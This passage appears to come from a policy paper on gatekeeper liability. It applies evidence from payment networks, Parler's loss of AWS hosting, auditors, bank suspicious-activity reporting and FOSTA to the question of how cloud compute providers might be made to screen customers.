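Brand owners, payment companies and the White House's intellectual property coordinator soon tried something similar by agreeing on a faster complaints process. A brand owner would make an undercover purchase and send the evidence to the card network. The network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or face fines and, ultimately, expulsion from the network. This partly solved the problem of jurisdiction, because a bank in Azerbaijan or Mauritius that could ignore an American company still had to follow Visa's rules.

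In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of complaints about merchant accounts. Over two years they placed 429 successful orders with 25 programmes selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software, and obtained records of which accounts had drawn complaints. With few exceptions, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then looked at the next purchase from the same programme, and compared these cases with those in which an account had disappeared without a complaint.

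| Accounts that disappeared | Next payment went through a different bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs, no complaint (141) | 47% | 18% |
| Drugs, after a complaint (32) | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint (16) | 50% | 38% |

In the remaining five of the 48 cases, the seller resurfaced at the same bank, so the banks usually did cut off sellers once somebody had pointed them out. Of the 43 seller accounts that left a bank after a complaint, 33 were followed by payments through another bank, a displacement rate of about 0.77. The rate was about 0.86 for drugs and 0.57 for software. The worked example in the last section broke even at a displacement rate of 0.87, so a duty with the same costs and benefits would barely have been worthwhile against the drug sellers and clearly worthwhile against the software sellers.

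These rates are based on a few dozen accounts, and they may be too low. Some sellers had learned to reject buyers they suspected of working undercover, so a failed purchase did not always mean the seller had closed. The comparison group is also a reason for caution, since 18 percent of all the accounts that disappeared without a complaint led to no further purchase, compared with 21 percent after a complaint. On these figures, complaints did much more to make sellers change banks than to make them quit.

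The case that complaints drove software sellers out of business rests more on what the sellers wrote at the time. In late November 2011, one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the closures to the persistence of one large software maker, which had gone after every programme and then each new account. Any bank that took on a software seller could expect a complaint, which had much the same effect as a shared refusal list.

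The forum participant exaggerated, though. At least two programmes survived by dropping the software maker's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. Their banks kept serving them because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. The software maker's complaints therefore left much of the trade in place.

Drug sellers held out better because their larger, more profitable business made each new attempt to find a bank more worthwhile. But changing banks was expensive. Banks commonly held back a tenth of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit that money, in many cases more than $1 million. Under the inequality, a displaced offender counts as a complete failure of gatekeeping, which is too harsh when moving costs that much. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and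 Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off payments also curbed services that knock websites offline for a fee.

Sellers also made their payments harder to identify by miscoding them. In 2010, nearly 90 percent of the drug payments in the researchers' purchases carried the correct category code. Visa singled out those codes for stricter treatment in 2011, and within about a year close to 70 percent of recent payments carried a false code. A regulator that measures s before a duty takes effect should therefore expect it to fall once offenders know what the gatekeeper is looking for.

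### A social network loses its cloud host

Parler was a social network popular with conservatives that did little to moderate its users' posts. It ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS). After supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, AWS told Parler that its failure to control violent content posed a "very real risk to public safety". AWS stopped hosting Parler on the night of January 10, and the network went offline.

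AWS had the evidence and the contractual right to suspend Parler. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), AWS had received reports about violent posts and could show the judge examples. Parler admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, but another clause let AWS suspend a customer in breach immediately. On January 21 the judge refused to order AWS to restore the service.

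Few compute providers would have such a clear signal. Other people could read Parler's posts, while a company training a model has no reason to show anyone what it is doing. Parler's case is better evidence about d. Parler estimated that AWS had only a third of the global cloud market, yet Parler could not move to another provider in time to stay online. According to Public Citizen, Parler complained in court that Amazon's rejection had made it toxic to other hosts. No formal refusal list existed, but news coverage of the rejection may have had some of the same effect.

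The block was only partly effective. By the day of the ruling, Parler had a bare-bones web presence through a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021). After a careful American supplier refused to serve it, Parler had found help from a company less exposed to American opinion.

The amount of displacement therefore depends on the period measured. It was zero on the morning of January 11 and had begun to rise ten days later. That delay may have been most of what AWS wanted, since it feared further violence in the days before the presidential inauguration on January 20. The same delay would matter much less to a company partway through a months-long training run, provided it had kept a copy of its work.

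### When the threat of leaving is enough

A company can successfully shop for a favourable auditor or credit rating agency even if none has refused it. In opinion shopping, a company looks for an auditor who will accept its favourable treatment of a disputed item in its accounts. In ratings shopping, a company selling bonds sounds out several agencies and hires the one that offers the best rating.

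This kind of shopping works even when everyone is honest. If three agencies assess a bond independently, and each is as likely to rate it too high as too low, the chance that at least one rates it too high is seven in eight. A seller who can choose among the three will therefore usually find a flattering rating.

Gatekeepers also have a reason to let misconduct through. *Gatekeeper Failures* (Fox 2008), a review of a book by John Coffee, explains that auditors and rating agencies are supposed to serve investors. But investors are too scattered to supervise them, and a company's managers hire and fire most of these gatekeepers. An auditor who expects an objection to lose them a client may therefore stay silent. Tuch, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that several gatekeepers often work on the same large deal, which can leave gaps between them.

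Shopping can therefore lower s as well as raise d. It also makes displacement easy to misread. If very few companies leave their auditors after a dispute, the auditors may be too powerful to escape, or they may no longer start disputes.

One remedy is to change who can dismiss the gatekeeper. After Enron collapsed, Congress made the auditors of listed companies report to a committee of independent directors instead of the chief financial officer, to whom they had typically reported. Fox and Coffee both thought the reform had to go further. A cloud company has no equivalent committee to protect it from pressure by a valuable customer. If Indosat did buy its servers in Jakarta only after lining up INF Tech as a customer, refusing INF Tech would have left it with about $100 million of hardware and nobody to rent it.

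## The costs of gatekeeping: false alarms, over-blocking and over-reporting

A gatekeeper that can block wrongdoers still has to find them among its honest customers. Kraakman's fourth condition is that the law can induce it to do so at a reasonable cost. When offenders are rare, nearly all the burden of screening falls on innocent customers.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a compute provider has 10,000 customers, of whom five are offenders. As in the earlier example, its screening flags 60 percent of offenders and 1 percent of innocent customers. It flags three offenders and about 100 innocent customers, so only about 3 percent of the customers it flags are offenders.

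Catching more offenders barely improves that figure. If the provider flagged all five, about 5 percent of its alarms would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would help much more, leaving about ten false alarms for three true ones. But the provider would have to examine each customer more closely, which costs more and intrudes on their privacy.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when offenders are common. Westat estimated that roughly four in five of E-Verify's initial alarms were correct. About one in 16 of the workers E-Verify checked was unauthorized, whereas one in 2,000 customers here is an offender.

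Even when few alarms are true, refusing every flagged customer can be worthwhile if the offenders would do enough harm. With the earlier figures, refusing the 100 innocent customers would cost them $200 million. If each of the three offenders would do $1 billion of harm, and half of those refused went elsewhere and did it anyway, refusing them would prevent $1.5 billion of harm, far more than the cost. If each would do only $10 million of harm, refusing them would prevent $15 million, far less than the cost.

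### Why a gatekeeper refuses too many customers

The provider won't make that calculation, because most of the costs and benefits go to other people. Suppose it earns $100,000 from each customer and pays a $10 million penalty for each offender it serves. A flagged customer has a 3 percent chance of being an offender, so the expected penalty is $300,000, and the provider will refuse all 103 flagged customers. It would refuse anyone whose chance exceeded 1 percent, because it doesn't count the $2 million that each innocent customer loses.

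Liability can cause over-blocking even when the gatekeeper has full information about the content. In an example from Spier and Van Loo, a user's content does 40 units of harm to outsiders, gives other users a benefit of 15 and earns the platform 30. The content is worth keeping because the total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm. But a platform that had to pay for the full harm would lose 10 by hosting the content, so it would remove it. Spier and Van Loo would subtract the other users' benefit from the harm and set damages at 25. The platform would then keep the content if it earned 30 from it, and remove it if it earned only 10, since the total benefit would then be less than the harm.

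A court would have to quantify the users' benefit, and Spier and Van Loo concede that measuring damages is imprecise. They still think over-blocking is a reason to adjust liability rather than abolish it, partly because platforms need users and lose money by removing too many. That incentive protects a cloud company's largest customers better than a two-person startup whose account is barely worth the cost of a second review.

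They also cite evidence that liability does not always stifle innovation. Viscusi and Moore found that manufacturers facing low to moderate product liability spent more on research as liability rose, while those facing high liability spent less. If gatekeepers respond similarly, the size of the penalty matters more than whether there is one.

### What banks report, and who uses it

Banks have the longest record of screening customers for the government. A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial firms filed 4.8 million of these reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which the law requires whether or not anything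 looks suspicious. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for calendar year 2025, up 8 percent from 2024.

Investigators use the reports more often to look up information for existing cases than to start new ones. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025, 88.6 percent had a main subject linked to at least one bank filing, but only 11.7 percent began with a filing. The subjects of five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly 0.4 percent of the year's 4.8 million. The share that proves useful to somebody must be higher, because 464 agencies can search the database and an old report may help years later. But FinCEN mostly starts with investigations and checks which reports relate to them, so its figures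 can't show how many of the year's reports were worth filing.

Some reports are filed without any suspicion. Cannabis is legal in many American states but illegal under federal law, so banks routinely file reports on cannabis businesses. About 80 percent of these record only that the customer is in the cannabis trade, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

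Writing reports takes a lot of staff time. FinCEN once estimated that a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete one. At that rate, 4.8 million reports would take between 2.4 million and 14.4 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,200 to 7,200 people. This excludes the time spent monitoring customers and dismissing alarms. Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance staff in 2016, more than three times as many as in 2004 (Van Loo 2020), though they dealt with far more than money laundering.

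### How larger fines can leave the government knowing less

A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a launderer, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what follows from this. His model has five steps:

1. A transfer is either legal or money laundering, and neither the bank nor the government knows which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which reveals an imperfect warning sign.
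3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The government sees whether the bank has filed a report and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

A report in this model conveys only a yes or a no. The bank can't fit everything that made it suspicious into a short form, and nobody can reconstruct its suspicions later.

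Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and that the warning sign appears in 90 percent of laundering transfers and 10 percent of legal ones. It then appears in 180 transfers, half of them laundering. Only ten of the other 820, or about 1.2 percent, are laundering. If the bank reports only the 180 with the warning sign, the government can concentrate on them. Suppose it uncovers the truth about 80 percent of the reported transfers and 2 percent of the rest. It then catches about 72 of the 100 laundering transfers.

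Now suppose the government raises the fine, and that filing a report costs the bank $100. If the bank doesn't report an ordinary-looking transfer, it pays the fine only if the transfer is laundering and the government finds out anyway. The chance of both is 1.2 percent of 2 percent, or about one in 4,200. Once the fine passes about $420,000, filing costs less than the expected fine, and the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. The government can then no longer use the reports to decide where to look. If it spreads the same total effort evenly, it uncovers 16 percent of transfers and catches only 16 launderers.

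A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs the bank $10 a transfer, it is worthwhile for the bank only once the fine reaches about $16,000. With no monitoring and no reports, the government again catches 16 launderers. The government therefore catches no more launderers with an excessive fine than with no fine, and under the excessive fine the bank also pays to monitor and report every transfer.

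In the model, the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates harder when the harm is greater, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be caught, and a lower fine keeps it from reporting everything. The fine should also fall when reporting gets cheaper. In the example, if software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, a fine of about $42,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything. Takáts suggests lower fines, a fine-free period for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, and each bank would still have a reason to file fewer weak reports.

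His evidence is suggestive. American fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more reports every year, but prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions regardless of how suspicious they were. But national trends can't isolate the effect of fines, and prosecutors had other reasons to change their priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

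Better-controlled evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after anti-money-laundering inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model if Italian banks had been under too little pressure to begin with, but it is evidence against assuming that every increase in reporting is noise.

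The model also applies better to reports meant as warnings than to reports stored for later searches. An investigator who already has a name can search millions of weak reports without reading most of them. A government that wanted cloud companies to warn it of a dangerous training run in progress would have no name to search for, so it would suffer the full effect of over-reporting if every provider reported every large foreign customer.

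### Closed accounts and the political reaction

A bank can also protect itself by closing accounts. Suppose a money-transfer shop earns its bank $2,000 a year but sets off alarms that cost $3,000 to review. The bank has a reason to close the account even if it believes the owner is honest, and to close similar shops' accounts without examining each one. Bankers call this de-risking. About 13 percent of the cannabis-trade reports that The Marijuana Herald describes recorded a bank ending its relationship with a customer.

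Account closures became a political issue in the United States after conservatives, gun sellers and cryptocurrency firms complained that banks had dropped them for their views or their line of business. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking". It directed regulators to stop treating a customer's effect on a bank's reputation as a supervisory risk, and to look for banks that had closed accounts over customers' politics, religion or lawful business.

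Unlike the reporting rules, the order gave banks a reason to worry about wrongly closing an account. But the correction is uneven, because a politically prominent customer can make far more trouble for a bank than an immigrant who runs a money-transfer shop.

Regulators have also eased the reporting rules. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that they do not have to report a transaction merely because it is close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, or document every decision not to file. In 2026 the agencies proposed concentrating supervision on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). That would lower the expected penalty for a single missed customer, much as Takáts recommended. FinCEN still punishes willful violations heavily, and in August 2026 it fined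 UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer.

Several recent changes concern what firms must find out about customers. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. In November it proposed to confirm that banks need not re-verify a business customer's owners each time the customer opens another account (Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026)). The same month it abandoned plans to lower some thresholds for cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026)). Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings.

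Some of these savings lose more useful information than others. Dropping a repeated check on a customer the bank already knows probably loses little, but exempting American companies from reporting their owners removes information that could have helped identify who was behind a shell company.

### What happened after FOSTA

Internet platforms offer a test of what happens when lawmakers suddenly add liability. In April 2018 the United States enacted the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The law narrowed the immunity that Section 230 gave platforms and made it a crime to run a platform with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator recklessly disregards its contribution to sex trafficking.

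Craigslist was among the platforms that reacted before the law took effect. It closed its personal ads in March 2018, after Congress passed the bill, cutting off millions of lawful users to avoid liability for a few others. A site that can't easily tell a dating ad from a trafficker's ad can safely avoid liability only by checking every ad or closing the section.

Prosecutors, meanwhile, hardly used the new crime that FOSTA created. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that the Justice Department had brought one case under it by March 2021. No court had ordered restitution for victims, and a judge had dismissed the only civil suit for damages. Department officials explained that the law was new and that older statutes worked well. Between 2014 and 2020 the department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled such platforms, nearly all without using FOSTA.

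Many operators of commercial sex ad sites moved their platforms abroad, buyers and sellers scattered across other sites, and GAO reported that police found it harder to gather tips and evidence. *The Challenges of Illicit Ad Sites* (2022) counted at least 192 websites that carried ads for commercial sex or reviews by buyers in early 2022. According to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*, studies also suggest that the law put sex workers in more danger, because people who lost the sites they advertised on had to work on the street.

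FOSTA is not solely to blame. Federal authorities had seized Backpage, the largest site in the market, five days before the law took effect, and the auditors could not separate the effects of the two events, as FEDagent's *GAO Releases Report on Online Sex Trafficking and Enforcement Actions* points out. The seizure alone would have scattered Backpage's users. The stronger criticism of FOSTA is that it brought little benefit, since prosecutors hardly used the new crime in three years, which suggests they did not need it. Platforms' lawyers still had to take a possible 25-year sentence seriously, even if prosecutors seldom sought one.

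### Private decisions about public matters

If a government agency refuses someone a licence, that person can usually demand reasons and ask a court to review the decision, but a customer refused by a private gatekeeper has few such rights. The Freedom of Information Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, do not bind private firms. Van Loo writes that American courts have also consistently declined to hold private companies, even a monopoly electric utility, to the constitutional limits on government. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed duties would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

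A large firm could use that authority to its own advantage, for instance by writing rules its smaller rivals can't meet or demanding confidential information from a customer that is also a competitor. It could also do the job badly and still look diligent. In one case Van Loo recounts, a health care company sent a telemarketer written reprimands for misconduct. The company's representative then assured the telemarketer, "I just have to cover all bases", and signed off with "lol".

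Spier and Van Loo suggest barring platforms from removing users without notice and a chance to appeal. Similar rules already require credit card companies to investigate customers' complaints. In the example of 103 flagged customers, appeals could clear many of the 100 innocent ones, though the three offenders would appeal too and might win. An offender can also learn from the notice which behaviour set off the alarm.

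Bank regulators have found a partial answer to that problem. A bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and some banks took this to mean they should tell the customer nothing. In September 2026 five agencies clarified that banks may discuss the underlying facts, as Morrison Foerster explains. A bank can say it closed an account over suspected fraud, or ask where some money came from. A compute provider could likewise ask a customer about its owners or an unexplained payment without describing how its monitoring works.

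Thresholds spare most customers from screening. Suppose a rule covered only the largest 1,000 of the provider's 10,000 customers, and four of the five offenders were among them. Screening would catch two or three offenders and flag about ten innocent customers, so roughly a fifth of its alarms would be correct, compared with 3 percent without the threshold. But offenders can stay below the threshold. Money launderers split large cash deposits into amounts under $10,000, a practice called smurfing, and a company could similarly split its computing among several accounts or suppliers.

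A safe harbour protects a gatekeeper from penalties if it has carried out specified checks. This removes much of the pressure to refuse every doubtful customer, and may keep firms in the market that would leave if they were liable regardless of fault. But it also protects firms that do the checks only superficially, so somebody has to inspect how well they are done. Van Loo gives an encouraging example from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which found that credit reporting agencies were not properly monitoring the companies that supplied their data. Two years later, it found that the agencies' procedures had improved.

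Van Loo also raises the possibility of making gatekeepers publish annual reports on their enforcement. If these covered refusals, appeals and reversals, regulators could use the number of reversals as a minimum estimate of how many innocent customers a firm had turned away. The true number would be higher, because some of those customers would not appeal.

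## Choosing the gatekeeper's duty: strict liability, negligence, reporting or reward

How carefully a gatekeeper screens customers depends on both the size of the penalty and what triggers it. Lawmakers can make a gatekeeper pay whenever a customer does harm, only when it skipped a required check, or only when it knew what the customer was doing. They can also ask it only to report its suspicions, make it prove that a customer is harmless, or pay it for each offender it catches.

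### One cloud company under different rules

Suppose 100 companies that look alike apply to rent chips from a cloud company. One will use the chips for an attack that does $100 million of harm. The cloud company earns $100,000 from each customer. A background check costs $50,000 per applicant and has an 80 percent chance of catching the offender. For simplicity, assume the check never flags an honest applicant and refused applicants cannot rent elsewhere.

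Honest customers gain an average of $2 million each from the chips. Excluding the offender's gain, society gains about $183 million if the company checks all the applicants and serves those who pass, $108 million if it serves everyone unchecked, and nothing if it refuses everyone. A good rule would therefore lead the company to check. The table shows the company's expected profit per applicant if its prices stay the same.

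| Rule | Serve everyone unchecked | Check, then serve those who pass | Refuse everyone | Most profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $100,000 | $49,000 | 0 | Serve unchecked |
| Strict liability for the full harm | −$900,000 | −$151,000 | 0 | Refuse |
| Strict liability, penalty of $10 million | 0 | $29,000 | 0 | Check |
| Negligence: liable for the full harm if it skips the check | −$900,000 | $49,000 | 0 | Check |
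| Liable only if it knows of the offence | $100,000 | $49,000 | 0 | Serve unchecked |
| Reward of $10 million for catching an offender | $100,000 | $129,000 | 0 | Check |

### Strict liability and the uncertain customer

Economists often recommend strict liability for people who cause harm themselves, which means they pay even if they were careful. A factory that pays for all its pollution has reason to take every precaution worth its cost, and no court has to work out which precautions those are. But under the same rule, the cloud company would pay for all the harm while receiving only $100,000 of a $2.1 million benefit, so it would refuse every customer.

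Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, traced this kind of over-blocking to the gap between a gatekeeper's incentives and its users'. One of his examples was Yale, which gave its students internet access. In April 2000 the rock group Metallica sued Yale over students' use of the music-sharing service Napster, which Yale then promptly blocked. The students bore most of the loss from the block. An auction site that takes a percentage of each sale has more reason to hesitate before removing a listing, because it would lose its fee.

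Like the auction site, a cloud company loses revenue whenever it refuses a customer. Hamdani thought strict liability with a reduced penalty could work for such firms. In the example, any penalty between about $6 million and $25 million makes checking customers the most profitable choice. With a smaller penalty the company serves everyone unchecked, and with a larger one it refuses everyone. But a regulator can't find this range without knowing the company's profits and the odds of an offence. For small customers there may be no such range. If a startup would bring in only $40,000, no penalty could make the company spend $50,000 on checking it.

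The company could also raise its prices. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warned that this might drive away only the law-abiding clients. Under full strict liability, the cloud company has to charge each applicant about $150,000 more to break even. Honest customers who gain less than that from the chips will leave, but an offender who expects to make $3 million will stay. If half of the applicants leave, the same expected liability is spread over the remaining 50 customers, and the increase rises to $350,000. If half of those leave too, it rises to $750,000. This can continue until few honest customers remain.

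Hamdani assumes that clients differ in their intentions and that the gatekeeper can't fully tell them apart. He accepts that liability also leads gatekeepers to monitor clients, which slows the unravelling. The background check cuts the expected liability per applicant from $1 million to $200,000, and a check that caught 99 percent of offenders would cut it to $10,000. Strict liability is therefore a reasonable rule if the gatekeeper can sort its customers well, but a dangerous one if it can't tell its 100 applicants apart.

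### Partnoy's percentages and Coffee's caps

Frank Partnoy nonetheless wanted strict liability for auditors, investment banks and law firms, because he thought a defence based on care was worse. American securities law let many gatekeepers escape liability by showing "due diligence", meaning a reasonable investigation. Partnoy argued that this encouraged them to do expensive work to support the defence, and then to fight expensive lawsuits over whether the work was good enough. In one case he cited, managers at Aurora Foods allegedly fooled their auditors by disabling the accounting software and keeping a second set of books. Uncovering this would have cost so much that Partnoy saw almost no social value in a court deciding whether the auditors should have done it.

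Unlimited strict liability would have made gatekeeping unprofitable, so he proposed that the gatekeeper pay an agreed percentage of whatever its client paid in a settlement or judgment. The gatekeeper would publish the percentage, and the law would set a minimum, perhaps between 1 and 5 percent. Investors could then see how firmly an auditor stood behind a company's accounts.

John Coffee also favoured strict liability for auditors, but he expected the percentages to sink to the legal minimum, because only four large audit firms remained and managers with risky plans would prefer an auditor with little at stake. He proposed treating the auditor as an insurer and capping its liability at, for example, ten times the highest annual revenue it had recently earned from the client.

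Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, replied that revenue does not measure harm. Suppose a customer pays the cloud company $1 million a year, and the law could either cap the company's liability at $10 million based on that revenue or hold it liable for 10 percent of the harm. If an attack does $100 million of harm, the company faces $10 million in liability under either rule, which is enough to make it check. If the attack does $500 million of harm, the company faces $50 million under the percentage rule but still only $10 million under the cap.

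The difference affects how much checking the company will pay for. Suppose a second check costs $30,000 and catches half of the offenders who pass the first. It would save the company $50,000 per applicant under the percentage but only $10,000 under the cap, so the company would buy it only under the percentage. But it would then lose about $31,000 on each applicant unless it raised its prices.

Partnoy assumed that auditors often see signs of fraud without being able to confirm it. Ernst & Young, for instance, received warnings about an accounting scheme at the health care company HealthSouth nearly a year before it came to light. An auditor with such a warning could charge the client more or accept a smaller share of the client's liability. Coffee's cap discourages the higher fee because, at a multiple of ten, each extra dollar of revenue raises the auditor's maximum liability by ten dollars.

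Neither proposal is easy to apply to compute. Partnoy's percentage is a share of what the client pays in damages, and a foreign weapons laboratory would pay nothing. He also relied on investors to read the published percentages, but the victims of an attack have no say in which cloud company the attacker uses. Under Coffee's cap, an offender who needed only $50,000 of computing would expose the company to no more than $500,000, which is too little to make it check its customers.

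Residual liability would make the gatekeeper pay only the damages that the wrongdoer can't. Spier and Van Loo's economic case for platform liability supports something like this, since it relies heavily on bad actors being unable to pay and victims having no dealings with the platform. They would consider the risk of discouraging useful services both when choosing between strict liability and negligence and when setting the level of damages.

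If the offender in the example could pay $90 million, the cloud company would owe the other $10 million and would have reason to check. If the offender had nothing, the company would owe the full $100 million and would rather refuse the customer. Residual liability would therefore concentrate screening on customers with few assets, including honest startups as well as shell companies. Spier and Van Loo also assume that platforms can monitor cheaply with automated tools, which is more plausible for a public post or a product listing than for a private computation on a rented server.

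### Required checks, knowledge and presumptions

Under a negligence rule, the cloud company is liable only if it took too little care. In the example, it carries out the check, leaves its prices unchanged and serves everyone who passes. Hamdani saw negligence and detailed monitoring rules as ways to let the state decide how much monitoring is worthwhile, so the company's indifference to its customers' gains no longer matters.

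The state then needs to know which checks work. If the law requires only the first check, the company has no reason to buy the second one for $30,000, even though it would prevent $100,000 of expected harm per applicant. Gatekeepers may also care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, which Andrew Tuch, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lists among the known flaws of gatekeeper liability.

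Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Safety*, compared strict liability and negligence in a formal model of platforms that sell to consumers and also earn money from advertising or data. When consumers paid a positive price, both standards led to efficient precautions. But the model concerns harm to the platform's own consumers, so the result is little evidence of how either standard would work for a cloud company whose customer attacks strangers.

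Liability based on knowledge protects a company that did not know what its customer was doing. It also gives the company a reason not to find out, and in the example the company serves every customer without checking them. A court can reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Outsiders can also tell the company what its customers are doing, as brand owners did when they complained to card networks about counterfeiters' bank accounts.

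Notices can be wrong, however. American copyright law lets rightsholders ask a platform to remove material they believe infringes their rights. Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, explains that platforms often comply just to avoid liability. Huang would hold rightsholders strictly liable and suggests charging them a fee for each request. Notices also work only if someone outside the company can see the misconduct. A record label can search for its songs online, but an outsider would find it much harder to discover what a company is training on rented chips.

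A presumption treats a customer as suspect until the gatekeeper has evidence otherwise. American export rules already require this of foundries that make advanced chips. A regulator could also presume that anyone renting a large amount of compute is acting for a blacklisted company. A presumption gives honest customers a reason to hand over their documents, so it suits a gatekeeper that knows little about its customers, as long as the honest ones can easily prove their innocence.

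Suppose the presumption stops the offender 80 percent of the time, preventing $80 million of expected harm. If four of the 99 honest applicants can't produce the right papers, they lose $8 million between them, far less than the harm prevented. If 40 can't, their losses cancel out the benefit. A presumption about ownership is therefore easier to justify than one about purpose, since a company can show who owns it but can hardly prove that it will never misuse a chip.

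### Reporting a suspicion

Gadinis and Mangels's duty to report is meant for cases where a gatekeeper has reason to worry about a customer but not enough evidence to justify a refusal. It depends on the gatekeeper noticing something odd and the regulator being able to find out the rest. Suppose ten of the cloud company's applicants, including the offender, have slightly unusual ownership. Refusing all ten would cost the nine honest ones $18 million. If the company instead reports all ten and keeps serving them, a regulator with access to intelligence files may be able to identify the offender.

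Gadinis notes in *Collaborative Gatekeepers* that J.P. Morgan hired 8,000 people in 2014 alone to improve its compliance with the money-laundering rules behind the proposal. The bank had paid a $2.6 billion penalty after failing to spot Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. This is good evidence that penalties can change a bank's behaviour, but large fines can also push a company into reporting all 100 applicants, as Takáts's model predicts.

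A duty to report must include a duty to check customers. If the law covered only the suspicions a company already had, the company could avoid the duty by not checking anyone. If the customer is abroad, the regulator may have nobody to arrest. It then needs the power to order the cloud company to stop serving the customer, which makes the company a gatekeeper even under a reporting duty.

Huang compares gatekeepers with people who take precautions against crime. A homeowner who puts up barbed wire may injure an innocent passer-by, and a gatekeeper that screens customers can likewise harm innocent people. Employers who reject former offenders to protect themselves may increase reoffending, which harms the wider community. Gatekeepers may also screen too much to send wrongdoers to a competitor, which costs money without preventing wrongdoing. In principle, a customer could pay the gatekeeper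 to be less strict, but Huang assumes that poor information or weak competition often prevents such a bargain.

The effect of replacing investigators with harsher sentences depends on whether a gatekeeper must block offenders or report them. Suppose a government doubles prison sentences for offenders and halves its spending on investigations. A cloud company is then less likely to be penalised for serving an offender, because investigators find fewer of them. If the company must block offenders, it has less reason to check, since longer sentences don't make a refusal a stronger deterrent. If it must report them, longer sentences do make a report a stronger deterrent, so the overall effect on the company's behaviour is uncertain. A government that relies on gatekeepers to block offenders therefore can't safely replace investigators with harsher sentences.

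### Paying gatekeepers to catch offenders

All of these duties rely on the threat of a penalty. Cunningham (2007) argued in *Beyond Liability* that such threats can make gatekeepers avoid useful work. American auditors long resisted a duty to look for fraud, and gatekeepers fear that if they show they can do a task, they will be liable when they fail at it. Cunningham therefore wanted to explore rewards. He cites a "reverse negligence" proposal by Hamdani and Kraakman, under which outside directors could claim a reward after an event such as misreporting if they proved they had done their own jobs carefully.

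In the example, the cloud company will check applicants only if the reward exceeds about $6.4 million per offender, the same threshold as for a penalty. Unlike a penalty, a reward never gives the company a reason to refuse an honest applicant who has passed the check. With a reward of $10 million, the government would expect to pay $8 million to prevent $80 million of harm. In practice, though, the check would sometimes flag honest applicants, and a company that could earn $10 million from an accusation might not look hard for an innocent explanation. It might even seek out suspicious customers.

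Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Licensed Detection Agents* sets out a reward scheme in which banks would open their data to licensed specialist firms that look for offenders. Regulators would pay these firms for each report, plus a share of any penalties and seized assets. Payment per report would reward quantity, so the share of penalties would have to provide most of the incentive to find real offenders. That incentive would be hard to provide for compute, since a foreign offender may have nothing that an American court can seize.

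### When the client pays

Auditors are paid by the companies they audit, and by the time Enron collapsed in 2001, much of that pay was for work other than auditing. Arthur Andersen billed Enron $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting that year, according to FindLaw. The 1,240 American companies in a survey Partnoy cites also paid more for consulting, on average $3.2 million compared with $1.3 million for auditing. An auditor who upset a client's managers could therefore lose the larger consulting fees as well as the audit fee.

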